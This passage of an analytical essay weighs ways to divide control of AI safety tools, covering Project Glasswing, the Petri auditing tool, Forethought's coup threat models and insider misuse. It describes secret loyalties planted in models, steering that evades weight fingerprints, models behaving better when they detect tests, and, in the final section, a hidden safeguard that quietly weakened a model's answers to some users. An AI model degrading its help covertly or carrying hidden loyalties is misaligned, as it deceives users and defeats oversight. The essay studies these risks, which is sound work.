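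Many signatories also stand to make money. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. If models are cheap or free, customers have more to spend on both. Startups that build products on other companies' models would like to avoid the prices of the leading closed ones. Goodfire also signed, and its Silico platform is for customers who bring their own models, which are usually open. Another signatory, Andreessen Horowitz, told the House of Lords that the black-box problem was solved. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the letter supports its safety claims with little beyond a comparison with open-source software, so the long list of signatories is weaker evidence than it might seem.

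### Whether openness spreads power

The comparison with open-source software may not help advocates of open release much. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) doubts that open models will spread power in AI any more than open alternatives did in operating systems, where Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate. He also warns that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so society might take on the extra risk and get little decentralisation in return.

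Advocates reply that Aguirre should look at servers. Howard points out that nearly every website runs on open-source server software, usually on top of Linux, and David Siegel says in Fortune (2026) that GNU/Linux now powers most of the internet. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Red Hat founder Bob Young on the appeal of Linux: "What we really sell to our customers is control." Companies could build on Linux without anyone's permission, which allowed Google and Amazon to grow without depending on Microsoft.

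That is a good answer to the claim that open software changed nothing. Open source helped new companies challenge the old giant, but a few of them, including Google and Amazon, became giants themselves. Google is now on Aguirre's list of dominant companies.

In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), Tim Scott expects something similar with AI. He discusses the Open Weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott thinks both lead to a two-tier system, in which customisable models spread throughout the economy while a few companies keep the most powerful systems and the infrastructure behind them. *Pacing the Frontier* could even strengthen those companies, because governments would depend on them to define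 the dangers and help write the rules.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that open release gives outsiders more say over how people adapt and use a model, but large labs still have most of the computing power, data and skilled staff needed to build the next one. Release can also increase the original developer's influence, because the developer can put outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Anthropic could benefit from the circuit-tracing code in this way.

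Current market figures are hard to interpret. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through APIs, which let one program call another. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the letter, and uses the figure to argue for open models. The figure could equally suggest that years of open releases have done little to reduce the big providers' dominance. But API figures can miss models that companies run on their own machines, so the true concentration may be lower.

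The advocates' most ambitious argument for openness concerns future AI. According to *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), a closed system with general human-level abilities would give its owner unprecedented power if the owner could control it. If such systems were open, regulators could use them to keep companies in check, and consumers could use them to protect their own interests. But even with identical weights, a consumer with a laptop could have far less power than a company with a data centre, because the company could run vastly more copies.

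The shortage of computing power matters less for safety tools. The *Science* method needs so little that a university or a newspaper could use it to look for political bias in an open model. Publishing the tools lets more people check models, even if only a few companies can still build them. This claim is narrower than the letter's and easier to defend.

Open access still depends on companies continuing to release good models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for more than half of open-model downloads worldwide, but HRF reports that the company has since made its most advanced versions available only through its own services. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has promised further open releases from Meta, according to another HRF newsletter. Distribution is also concentrated. Gladstein writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, but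 he also writes that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. When Huang briefly seemed to have left Nvidia, people in the industry feared that the company's support for open models would fade. If that happened, existing copies would keep working, but outsiders would have fewer new models to inspect.

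## The case for dividing control, and the ways to do it

A safety tool can be shared among a modest number of separate holders, rather than kept by one company or released to everyone. For example, a company could give a steering method only to three universities, two government institutes and a rival. Supporters of divided control think this can avoid much of the danger of both secrecy and full release.

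Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, argues for dividing control. It deals mostly with dangerous AI capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to safety tools. Nobody can resist the abuse of a capability that only one actor has, and releasing it to the public also gives it to terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as auditors, government safety institutes and members of both the executive and the legislature, and having more than one of these parties monitor how people use them. Banning everyone from using a capability is safe only if nobody can get around the ban, because the first person to do so would be the only one with the capability.

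A rough calculation shows why a few extra holders could help. Suppose each of *k* holders has a chance *q* of becoming corrupt and a chance *p* of letting the tool leak to criminals, all independently. The chance that every holder is corrupt, with nobody honest left to object, is *q*ᵏ. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *q* is 20% and *p* is 2%, those are the risks with one holder. With three holders, the risk that all are corrupt falls to 0.8%, and the risk of a leak rises to about 6%. With ten, it is almost impossible that all are corrupt, but the risk of a leak is about 18%.

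These figures are invented, and the formula overstates the benefit of dividing control. Holders who share a funder or a government do not become corrupt independently of each other. An honest holder also helps only if it can see what a corrupt one is doing and stop it.

### Using a tool without getting a copy

Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for letting outsiders use a system that stays on the holder's own machines. His Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws partly on 42 interviews to examine why AI researchers find it hard to share their work this selectively. He borrows the idea of a "knowledge-control regime" from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner. Such a regime is any set of rules or customs that govern who may see, use or pass on a piece of knowledge, such as patents or military secrecy.

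AI research has its own regime, built around conferences. When researchers publish a paper, their colleagues expect them to post the code, and often the trained model, so that others can check the result. After that, the researchers can demand a citation but can't stop anyone from using the work. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific knowledge rather than as potentially hazardous machines. The team behind the *Science* steering method followed this custom when it put its code online.

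With structured access, the holder of a tool can allow some uses and withhold others, which it can't do once the code is published. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a closed model represents deception while it answers certain questions. The researcher sends the questions to the company, whose computers check the model's activity against the deception pattern and return only a score. The researcher never receives the pattern, so they can't use it for steering. The company can also record requests and limit their number. However, the researcher has to trust the company to report the real scores.

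*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues more broadly that other measures can provide many of the benefits of open release. They say openness lets outsiders evaluate a model, speeds up useful research and spreads control over AI. Developers could get some of the benefit of outside evaluation by giving auditors special access, and some of the research benefit through secure collaborations with outside researchers. To spread control, Seger and colleagues suggest giving more people a part in decisions about how companies develop and govern AI.

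They admit that these substitutes have shortcomings. An auditor with good access can find many of the faults that a member of the public could find in an open model. Public consultation, the third substitute, seems the weakest because it gives people little control if the company can ignore the result.

Seger and colleagues also want standards for releasing each component of a model, based on what people could do with different combinations of components. This is useful for safety tools because the risk of publishing steering code depends on whether the weights are also public.

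The main ways to divide control differ in who makes the decisions and who watches the people making them.

| Arrangement | Who admits users | Who can revoke access | Who inspects the holder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The holder | The holder, or a government that can give it orders | Nobody, unless the holder agrees or the law requires it | The holder favours its friends, or an approved user leaks the tool |
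| Release in tiers | The holder, after risk tests; the last tier is open to all | The holder until public release, then nobody | Whoever checks the tests | The tests miss a danger, or a rival publishes anyway |
| Nonprofit steward | The steward, or nobody if the code is open | The steward, or nobody if the code is open | The steward's board, and regulators to a limited extent | Money runs out, or a funder gains influence |
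| Several rival holders | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own users | The other holders, if they have enough access | The rivals collude, or one outside interest controls them all |
| State licensing or supervision | A government agency | The agency or a court | Legislators, courts and outside auditors | Industry captures the agency, or the government abuses its power |

### Vetted access and Project Glasswing

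Project Glasswing is a large practical test of vetted access. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced that roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, had access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for security flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. This expansion added more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

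Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the newcomers are companies or nonprofits that maintain software for others, so fixing a flaw in their code also protects the many others who use it.

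By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, which is a strong argument for letting defenders go first. They may have repaired fewer, since Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing what the model finds. A list of unfixed serious flaws is worth stealing, and admitting more partners gives more people part of it.

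The main objection is that a single company decided who could protect themselves first. Anthropic set the security requirements, estimated the damage an attack might do and chose the partners. Two of the first partners, Google and Amazon's cloud business, belong to companies that have invested in Anthropic. Both run systems that huge numbers of people rely on, so anyone making the choice would probably have included them. But a water company that Anthropic turned down could not have got the same model from anyone else.

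The June announcement describes no appeal process, no rule for removing a partner, and no outside review of Anthropic's choices. Anthropic operates the model, so it can presumably cut off a partner at any time. Ten days after the announcement, the US export controls on Anthropic's newer models showed that a government can end access too.

Anthropic consulted the US government, the security industry and people who maintain open-source software before expanding the project. It also had to hurry, because it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and an international committee might have needed most of that time to agree on a list of partners. Urgency is quite a good excuse for the first 50 partners, but it gets weaker as the project grows, because Anthropic has had more time to publish detailed criteria and let someone else hear appeals.

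Anthropic does not think hand-picking can last. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced security tools, and it wants to release models with Mythos-level abilities generally once it has safeguards good enough to prevent misuse. In June it said it had not built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. In the meantime, it planned to expand a Cyber Verification Program, which would approve organisations for specific defensive tasks. It was also giving trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had made to help partners find flaws faster.

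A year earlier, Forethought had similarly recommended sharing powerful hacking abilities first with the people who secure critical systems, and having several parties monitor even this defensive use. Without this monitoring, someone whose job is to find and repair flaws could secretly keep one to exploit. Glasswing follows the first part of this advice, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether anyone outside the company monitors how partners use the model.

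### Release in tiers after risk tests

Vetted access keeps the number of users small, while tiered release lets it grow as evidence of safety accumulates and may end with publication. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes tiered release for open-weight models. Government safety institutes would help define dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would first have to show that people could not easily use them for serious harm.

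It could do this with a safety case, a method the UK AI Security Institute has been developing. The developer makes a precise claim, such as that the model gives a novice no significant help in making a pathogen, then presents the evidence and explains how it supports the claim. Evaluators can challenge the evidence or the reasoning. For an open model, they would also have to consider what it could do after someone had retrained it. Seger and colleagues point out that ordinary tests before release may not reveal this.

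A similar system for tools could begin with a few auditors, then admit registered researchers, and finally let anyone download the code. Developers would find it hard to decide when to widen access, because a tool's risk depends on which models are available. A steering method may be harmless while people can only use it on small models. If a company publishes a far more capable model a year later, anyone who kept the code can use it on that model, so evaluators would have to judge the tool's risk when combined with models that don't exist yet.

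OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing successively larger versions over several months. Shevlane's account stresses how much staged release depends on other people's cooperation. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the full version, and other researchers later replicated it too.

The problem has grown as more companies have learned to build strong models. CFG compares Anthropic, which flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open model R1 scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. The comparison shows that one company's caution achieves little if another can publish a similar model with few checks. It does not prove that R1 was more dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure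 skill at making weapons and Anthropic had not disclosed all of its tests.

Tests that everyone had to pass would help with this. But CFG notes that safety institutes have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's focuses more on particular applications.

### A nonprofit steward for Petri

Anthropic has also given up control of a safety tool altogether. Petri, which it released as open source in October 2025, tests a model for tendencies such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

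In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would regard its results as neutral. A third version of Petri came out at the same time, with an add-on called Dish that makes tests more realistic by using the same instructions and surrounding software as the real product. Realism matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

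Meridian's power over Petri comes from maintaining the official version, where it chooses which scenarios to include and how the judge should score them. If it dropped a test for some kind of deception, every developer that relied on the standard settings could miss the problem. But the code was already public, so Meridian can't control who uses it, and anyone who disliked the change could keep using the old code or start a rival version. This makes Meridian much easier to replace than a steward of secret code would be.

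According to the encyclopedia article *Joseph J. Allaire*, Allaire, a software entrepreneur, co-founded Meridian in 2025 after leading the development of Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, at the UK AI Security Institute. He is also a visiting researcher at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. This background makes him well qualified and gives him closer ties to governments than to any one AI company.

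It is much less clear who funds Meridian and who sits on its board. Anthropic named neither when it announced the transfer. Meridian is a US charity, a 501(c)(3), so it can't distribute profits to its founders. Such organisations normally file a yearly return that lists their directors, but most can keep their donors' names private. An AI company could in principle be a major donor without Petri's users knowing, though there is no evidence that one is. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, sensibly advises companies to ask about Meridian's funding, board and conflicts of interest before treating Petri's results as fully independent.

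Other nonprofits disclose more. Epoch AI, a research group, lists every donation it received of at least $70,000 in *Funders*, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. But disclosing its funders does not make a nonprofit independent of them. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding, worth $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. A nonprofit that hopes to rely on this money has a reason to want AI companies to do well, even if it never takes money from them directly.

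Stewards can also run short of money. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* is a funding request for a collection of tests used by the British and American government institutes, among others. Its maintainers needed $50,000 to keep the collection running while they looked for more varied sources of income. That is tiny compared with what AI companies spend, and any of them could have paid it and earned some gratitude.

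If an independent steward closes, the industry may take its place without anyone having plotted to remove it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists financed. The Meridian Institute (no connection with Meridian Labs) used to manage it. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded, took over the fund.

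Nonprofit control also does not always survive a conflict with the business it oversees. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen trace how safety concerns led OpenAI to put a nonprofit above its commercial arm, and how that structure contributed to friction on the board and the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Meridian's position should be simpler because it has no large business of this kind to control.

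Giving Petri to a nonprofit also leaves open who runs it, so Anthropic can still test its own models and choose which results to publish. Miles Brundage, who was lead author on the 2018 report on malicious use, wants outsiders to do the testing. Fortune (2026) reports that he founded a nonprofit called AVERI to press for external audits, on the principle that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. Combining a neutral tool with an independent tester would be much stronger than using either alone.

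### Rival holders and checks inside each one

Several companies with similar tools and models could check one another even if none of them is neutral. A company has a commercial reason to expose a rival's hidden bias, and customers can compare the models' answers. Forethought adds that if several projects are about equally capable, governments can use one project's AI to monitor another's in sensitive places such as the military. A secret loyalty in one company's models would then do less damage.

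Forethought is wary of proposals to merge American AI development into one national project. Such a project would know far more than anyone else about planting and detecting secret loyalties. Outsiders could not audit it well, and its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems that helped with them might have the same secret loyalties. It would also have no competitors to push it to share its best work.

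Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety and better protect the weights from foreign spies. Each extra company with advanced tools is another place someone can steal them from.

Rivalry also provides less protection if one event can corrupt everyone. In the earlier calculation, three independent holders with a 20% risk each had a 0.8% chance of all going wrong. If there is also a 5% chance that a government successfully pressures all three at once, the total rises to about 5.8%, and adding more companies under the same government cannot bring it below 5%. Adding a holder in another country could, but many governments would see sharing their best tools abroad as a security risk.

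Rival companies also have only black-box access to each other's public models, and no access to the versions used internally. Forethought therefore combines competition with safeguards inside each developer. It suggests rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help plant secret loyalties. Different teams would handle different stages of training, several people would review the code, and nobody, however senior, could authorise their own access to a model without safeguards. A designated team would try to break these defences before a malicious actor did.

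Forethought wants outside auditors who look for hidden loyalties to have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code, its history and other records. It also wants companies to share their detection research with these auditors. This is a direct case for dividing control of inspection tools, because an auditor with worse tools than the company may miss what the company has hidden. If a company refuses full access, Forethought would accept a more limited outside audit alongside a deeper internal one. Tests of what auditors can find with different levels of access show how much this compromise weakens the outside audit.

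One of the simpler safeguards is a digital fingerprint of the weights. Just after training, the developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns them into a short code, and stores the code in several safe places. Changing even one weight would produce a different code, so anyone who recomputes it later can tell whether someone has altered the model.

But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the developer took the fingerprint. It would also miss steering, which doesn't change the weights, so a company could pass every fingerprint check while tilting its model's answers towards a politician. To catch that, an inspector would need to examine the software and computers that run the model for customers.

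Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still thinks they are worth having. Abolishing an efficient and popular rule will attract attention, and a leader who sees no easy opportunity for a coup may never consider one. Some protections are also outside a leader's sole control, such as government oversight or contract terms that the technology enforces.

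### State licensing and supervision

Forethought asks governments to require these safeguards through laws, regulation and the contracts under which they buy AI. Unlike nonprofits or a company's rivals, a state can demand entry to the company, punish a refusal and apply the same rules to every developer in the country. Seger and colleagues also saw a role for licences, fines and liability, because they expected some developers would not adopt safe release practices voluntarily.

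The regulator then needs supervision too. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a critique of Executive Order 14409, a US presidential order that provides for secret benchmarks for frontier models. According to the critique, the order combines setting the standards with verifying models against them, which leaves no outside experts in a position to catch mistakes. The order also provides for "trusted partners" without established criteria for choosing them, so no one can judge whether a candidate qualifies. Anthropic, by contrast, published some of its reasons for choosing Glasswing partners.

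FAS proposes that the Department of Defense name federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government, as independent assessors of the standards. This would bring in more expertise and make honest errors easier to spot. It would protect less against political pressure, since the centres depend on government funding and the department would choose them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his plan, the law would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

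David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford compliance staff, and a company that helps write the rules may write them to suit its existing practices. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so Anthropic was not the only leading company that wanted a slower pace.

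In the plan's defence, the waiting period would apply to companies with much stronger models, including Anthropic, but not to a startup that adapts someone else's model. Evaluators inside the laboratories would also see things that Anthropic can now keep private, which a company would be unlikely to ask for if it only wanted to hurt its competitors.

Evaluators' independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them. OpenAI itself chose the outside groups, including Goodfire, that assess its models from inside the company. If a new law let companies keep choosing their evaluators, they might prefer ones who cause little trouble. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators, pay them from a charge on all developers and protect their right to report what they find. Companies would find this system much harder to capture, although the government could still pressure the evaluators.

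Few of these arrangements have legal force. Amodei's plan, Forethought's safeguards and CFG's tiers are proposals. Glasswing and OpenAI's embedded assessments are voluntary programmes, and Anthropic chose to give Petri away. Executive Order 14409 is in effect, but it is an instruction to the US government that a later president can revoke. The June export controls also had legal force, but they restricted who could use two models and gave nobody a right to inspect Anthropic.

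The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, a binding law that allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. CFG describes a network of evaluators that the EU's AI Office was setting up to help enforce the Act, and warns that regulators might examine closed models thoroughly while letting equally capable open ones through with little scrutiny. The Act regulates AI models and systems but does not settle who should hold the tools for inspecting or steering them.

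## Do organisations that control such tools become corrupted?

Dividing control takes time and money and puts a tool in more hands, so it makes sense only if holders do become corrupted. The earlier calculations used invented rates, such as a 3% chance per year, because nobody has measured the real rate. Companies have had strong models and precise tools for changing them for only a few years, and a holder that abuses them has good reason to hide it. The evidence consists of a few incidents, some laboratory experiments and several forecasts of much worse events than those incidents.

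### Insiders who abuse their access

The nearest thing to a confirmed case at an AI company involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began telling users who had asked about something else about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the chatbot's standing instructions without permission, so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. It did not name the person. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

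Users noticed both changes quickly. Grok kept bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in the earlier case users could see its instructions by asking for them. Neither change involved a safety tool. A steering vector leaves no written instruction for users to find, and a weak one would not bring up the same subject in every conversation, so a more careful insider using one could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

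Intelligence agencies have a longer record with powerful tools and vetted staff. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general listed twelve confirmed cases since 2003 of people deliberately misusing the agency's interception systems. In several cases, they spied on partners or former partners. One person looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on the first day of access. Twelve cases in a decade is not many for an agency of that size, but the true number is probably higher, because the agency learned of some cases only because the person admitted it.

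These people broke their organisation's rules. The cases reveal little about a chief executive, who may be able to change the rules instead.

### Experiments on power and honesty

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested whether power itself makes people behave worse when small sums of money are at stake. Some participants became leaders and decided the payouts for themselves and their followers. A leader could help the whole group, or earn more personally while reducing the group's total. The experiment varied how many followers and options each leader had.

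In the first experiment, with 478 participants, having more followers and more options each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions and also measured their personality and testosterone. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. People who scored well on honesty took less at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is a reason to doubt that choosing honest holders would solve the problem.

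DeCelles and colleagues (2012) got a more hopeful result in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* They measured "moral identity", or how important it is to someone to have traits such as being fair and caring, in 173 working adults and 102 students. Some students wrote about a time they felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

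Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Of those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5. The survey of working adults found a similar pattern in how they treated their employers. On this evidence, power makes people's existing moral identity matter more to how they behave, so choosing carefully who holds it could help a lot.

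The 2015 experiments are probably closer to the situation of someone who holds a safety tool, because their leaders had real control over other people's money and used it repeatedly. The students in 2012 only remembered feeling powerful and made a single choice. Many social psychology findings that rely on a short writing exercise have also failed to replicate. Selecting for moral identity would be hard in any case, because a job applicant can claim to care about fairness.

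Neither study is a good guide to how often an AI company would become corrupted. Watchful colleagues, activity logs and the risk to their reputation might restrain an executive. The participants had none of these restraints, but they also had only a few dollars to gain. Both studies are about individuals, and an organisation can drift from its purpose even if nobody in it is getting greedier.

### Forecasts of a seizure of power

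Forethought's 2025 report on coups deals with abuse on a far larger scale. It names three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person ("singular loyalty"). Forethought worries most about armies, because a head of state could push for military AI that puts the leader's orders ahead of the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

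Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are most likely to create secret loyalties in AI models. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, and no other person would need to know. Safety tools matter most here because the training methods that make a model follow a published constitution can also make it follow a hidden one, and a company that keeps the best inspection tools to itself is unlikely to get caught.

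Exclusive access means a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps citing security. They could use it to design weapons, take over military robots by hacking, or look for weak points in a constitution. Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse, because someone with much better AI than the auditors could hide a loyalty from them.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to rely on such systems. Forethought makes no claim about how many powerful people would want to seize control. It notes that someone could start out wanting much less, or come to believe that taking power was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

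For a while, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos's hacking abilities, through Project Glasswing. This shows that a single company can be the first to hold one of the abilities on Forethought's list. It is not an example of corruption, because Anthropic used this control to help defenders.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. These figures assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem.

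If *c* is the chance that both assumptions hold, these scenarios contribute *c* × 23% to the overall risk. A *c* of 50% would give about 11.5%, including 4% from company leaders acting alone. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The essay also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it is not an independent check on the coup report.

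The reasoning is more useful than the percentages. nonplus gives company leaders a fairly low figure because they would have to get past their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. In this estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a top AI company. If this is right, taking safety tools away from companies and giving them to a government could increase the risk of corruption, especially if the government answers to one person.

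Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is more worried about companies. Societies will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to patch software before attackers exploit it, and armies may end up depending on it completely. The leading companies are currently within a few months of each other, but one that pulled ahead while AI was rapidly improving itself could gain unprecedented power. The disagreement is partly about whether a government could still stop a company it depended on for defence. In 2026, the US government could stop one quite easily, as Anthropic's experience in June showed.

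### OpenAI's retreat from openness

Institutional drift is easier to document because an organisation's public statements stay on record. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

OpenAI's founders already expected this openness to end. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk and other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued.

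The public position changed more slowly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In 2019, it gave the risk of misuse as its reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages, and created a commercial arm that could take investors' money. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 as a paid service and did not release the weights. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

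That last explanation is unusually candid, but both reasons favour secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that the early openness had been a mistake and that this would soon be obvious to everyone. He may well have been sincere, but an organisation that has drifted from its original aims usually has some sincere people in it, and their arguments are more readily accepted when they also suit the business.

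OpenAI has also become a little more open again. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By then, cheap and popular Chinese open models had made openness commercially attractive again, so this reversal doesn't help distinguish between the two motives either.

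Musk's lawsuit could have produced a legal finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and his top deputy of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. In May 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

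The verdict leaves the main question open. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jury answered only questions about the time limit and never considered the allegations. Musk announced an appeal. He is not a neutral defender of the founding promise, since xAI competes with OpenAI and the 2016 email shows that he accepted less openness early on.

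Time limits on lawsuits are also a particular problem when an organisation drifts from its promises. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off dates for the three claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. Someone who sues after the first small step may have little harm to show, and someone who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. A promise about who will get a safety tool would be easier to enforce if it listed the events that count as breaking it.

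### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's brief experiment with hidden safeguards in June 2026 is the most relevant episode, because it involved steering a model against some of its users. Fable 5 came out on 9 June with a 319-page system card. On page 13, Anthropic announced new measures to make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. The examples it gave of such work were building the systems for a model's main training run, connecting many computers for training, and designing AI chips.

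Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by changing the user's prompt, applying steering vectors, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

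The hidden measure worsened only the model's help with frontier model development. The original card lists distillation, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as an area where the safeguards would be visible. Some later accounts, including the Stimson Center's, mistakenly describe the hidden measure as applying to distillation.

The 0.03% figure is an average over all traffic, so the share of weakened answers could have been much higher for the affected organisations. If they made up 0.1% of all organisations and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer (0.03% divided by 0.1%). If they each sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%. Anthropic did not publish enough to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Either way, a laboratory working on new training methods could have had a much worse tool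 than it was paying for.

Anthropic gave a safety reason in its *System Card* (2026). The company is concerned about speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe this danger is. Its terms already banned people from using Claude to build competing models, but some people may ignore a written ban, so Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well.

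*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's separate explanation for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way past it, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it sooner, with few false alarms. This is a real engineering advantage, and the argument resembles the one for keeping some deception tests secret. But a secret test doesn't damage anyone's work, whereas this safeguard could have led an academic measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research to publish a false result without knowing that the safeguard had weakened the model's performance.

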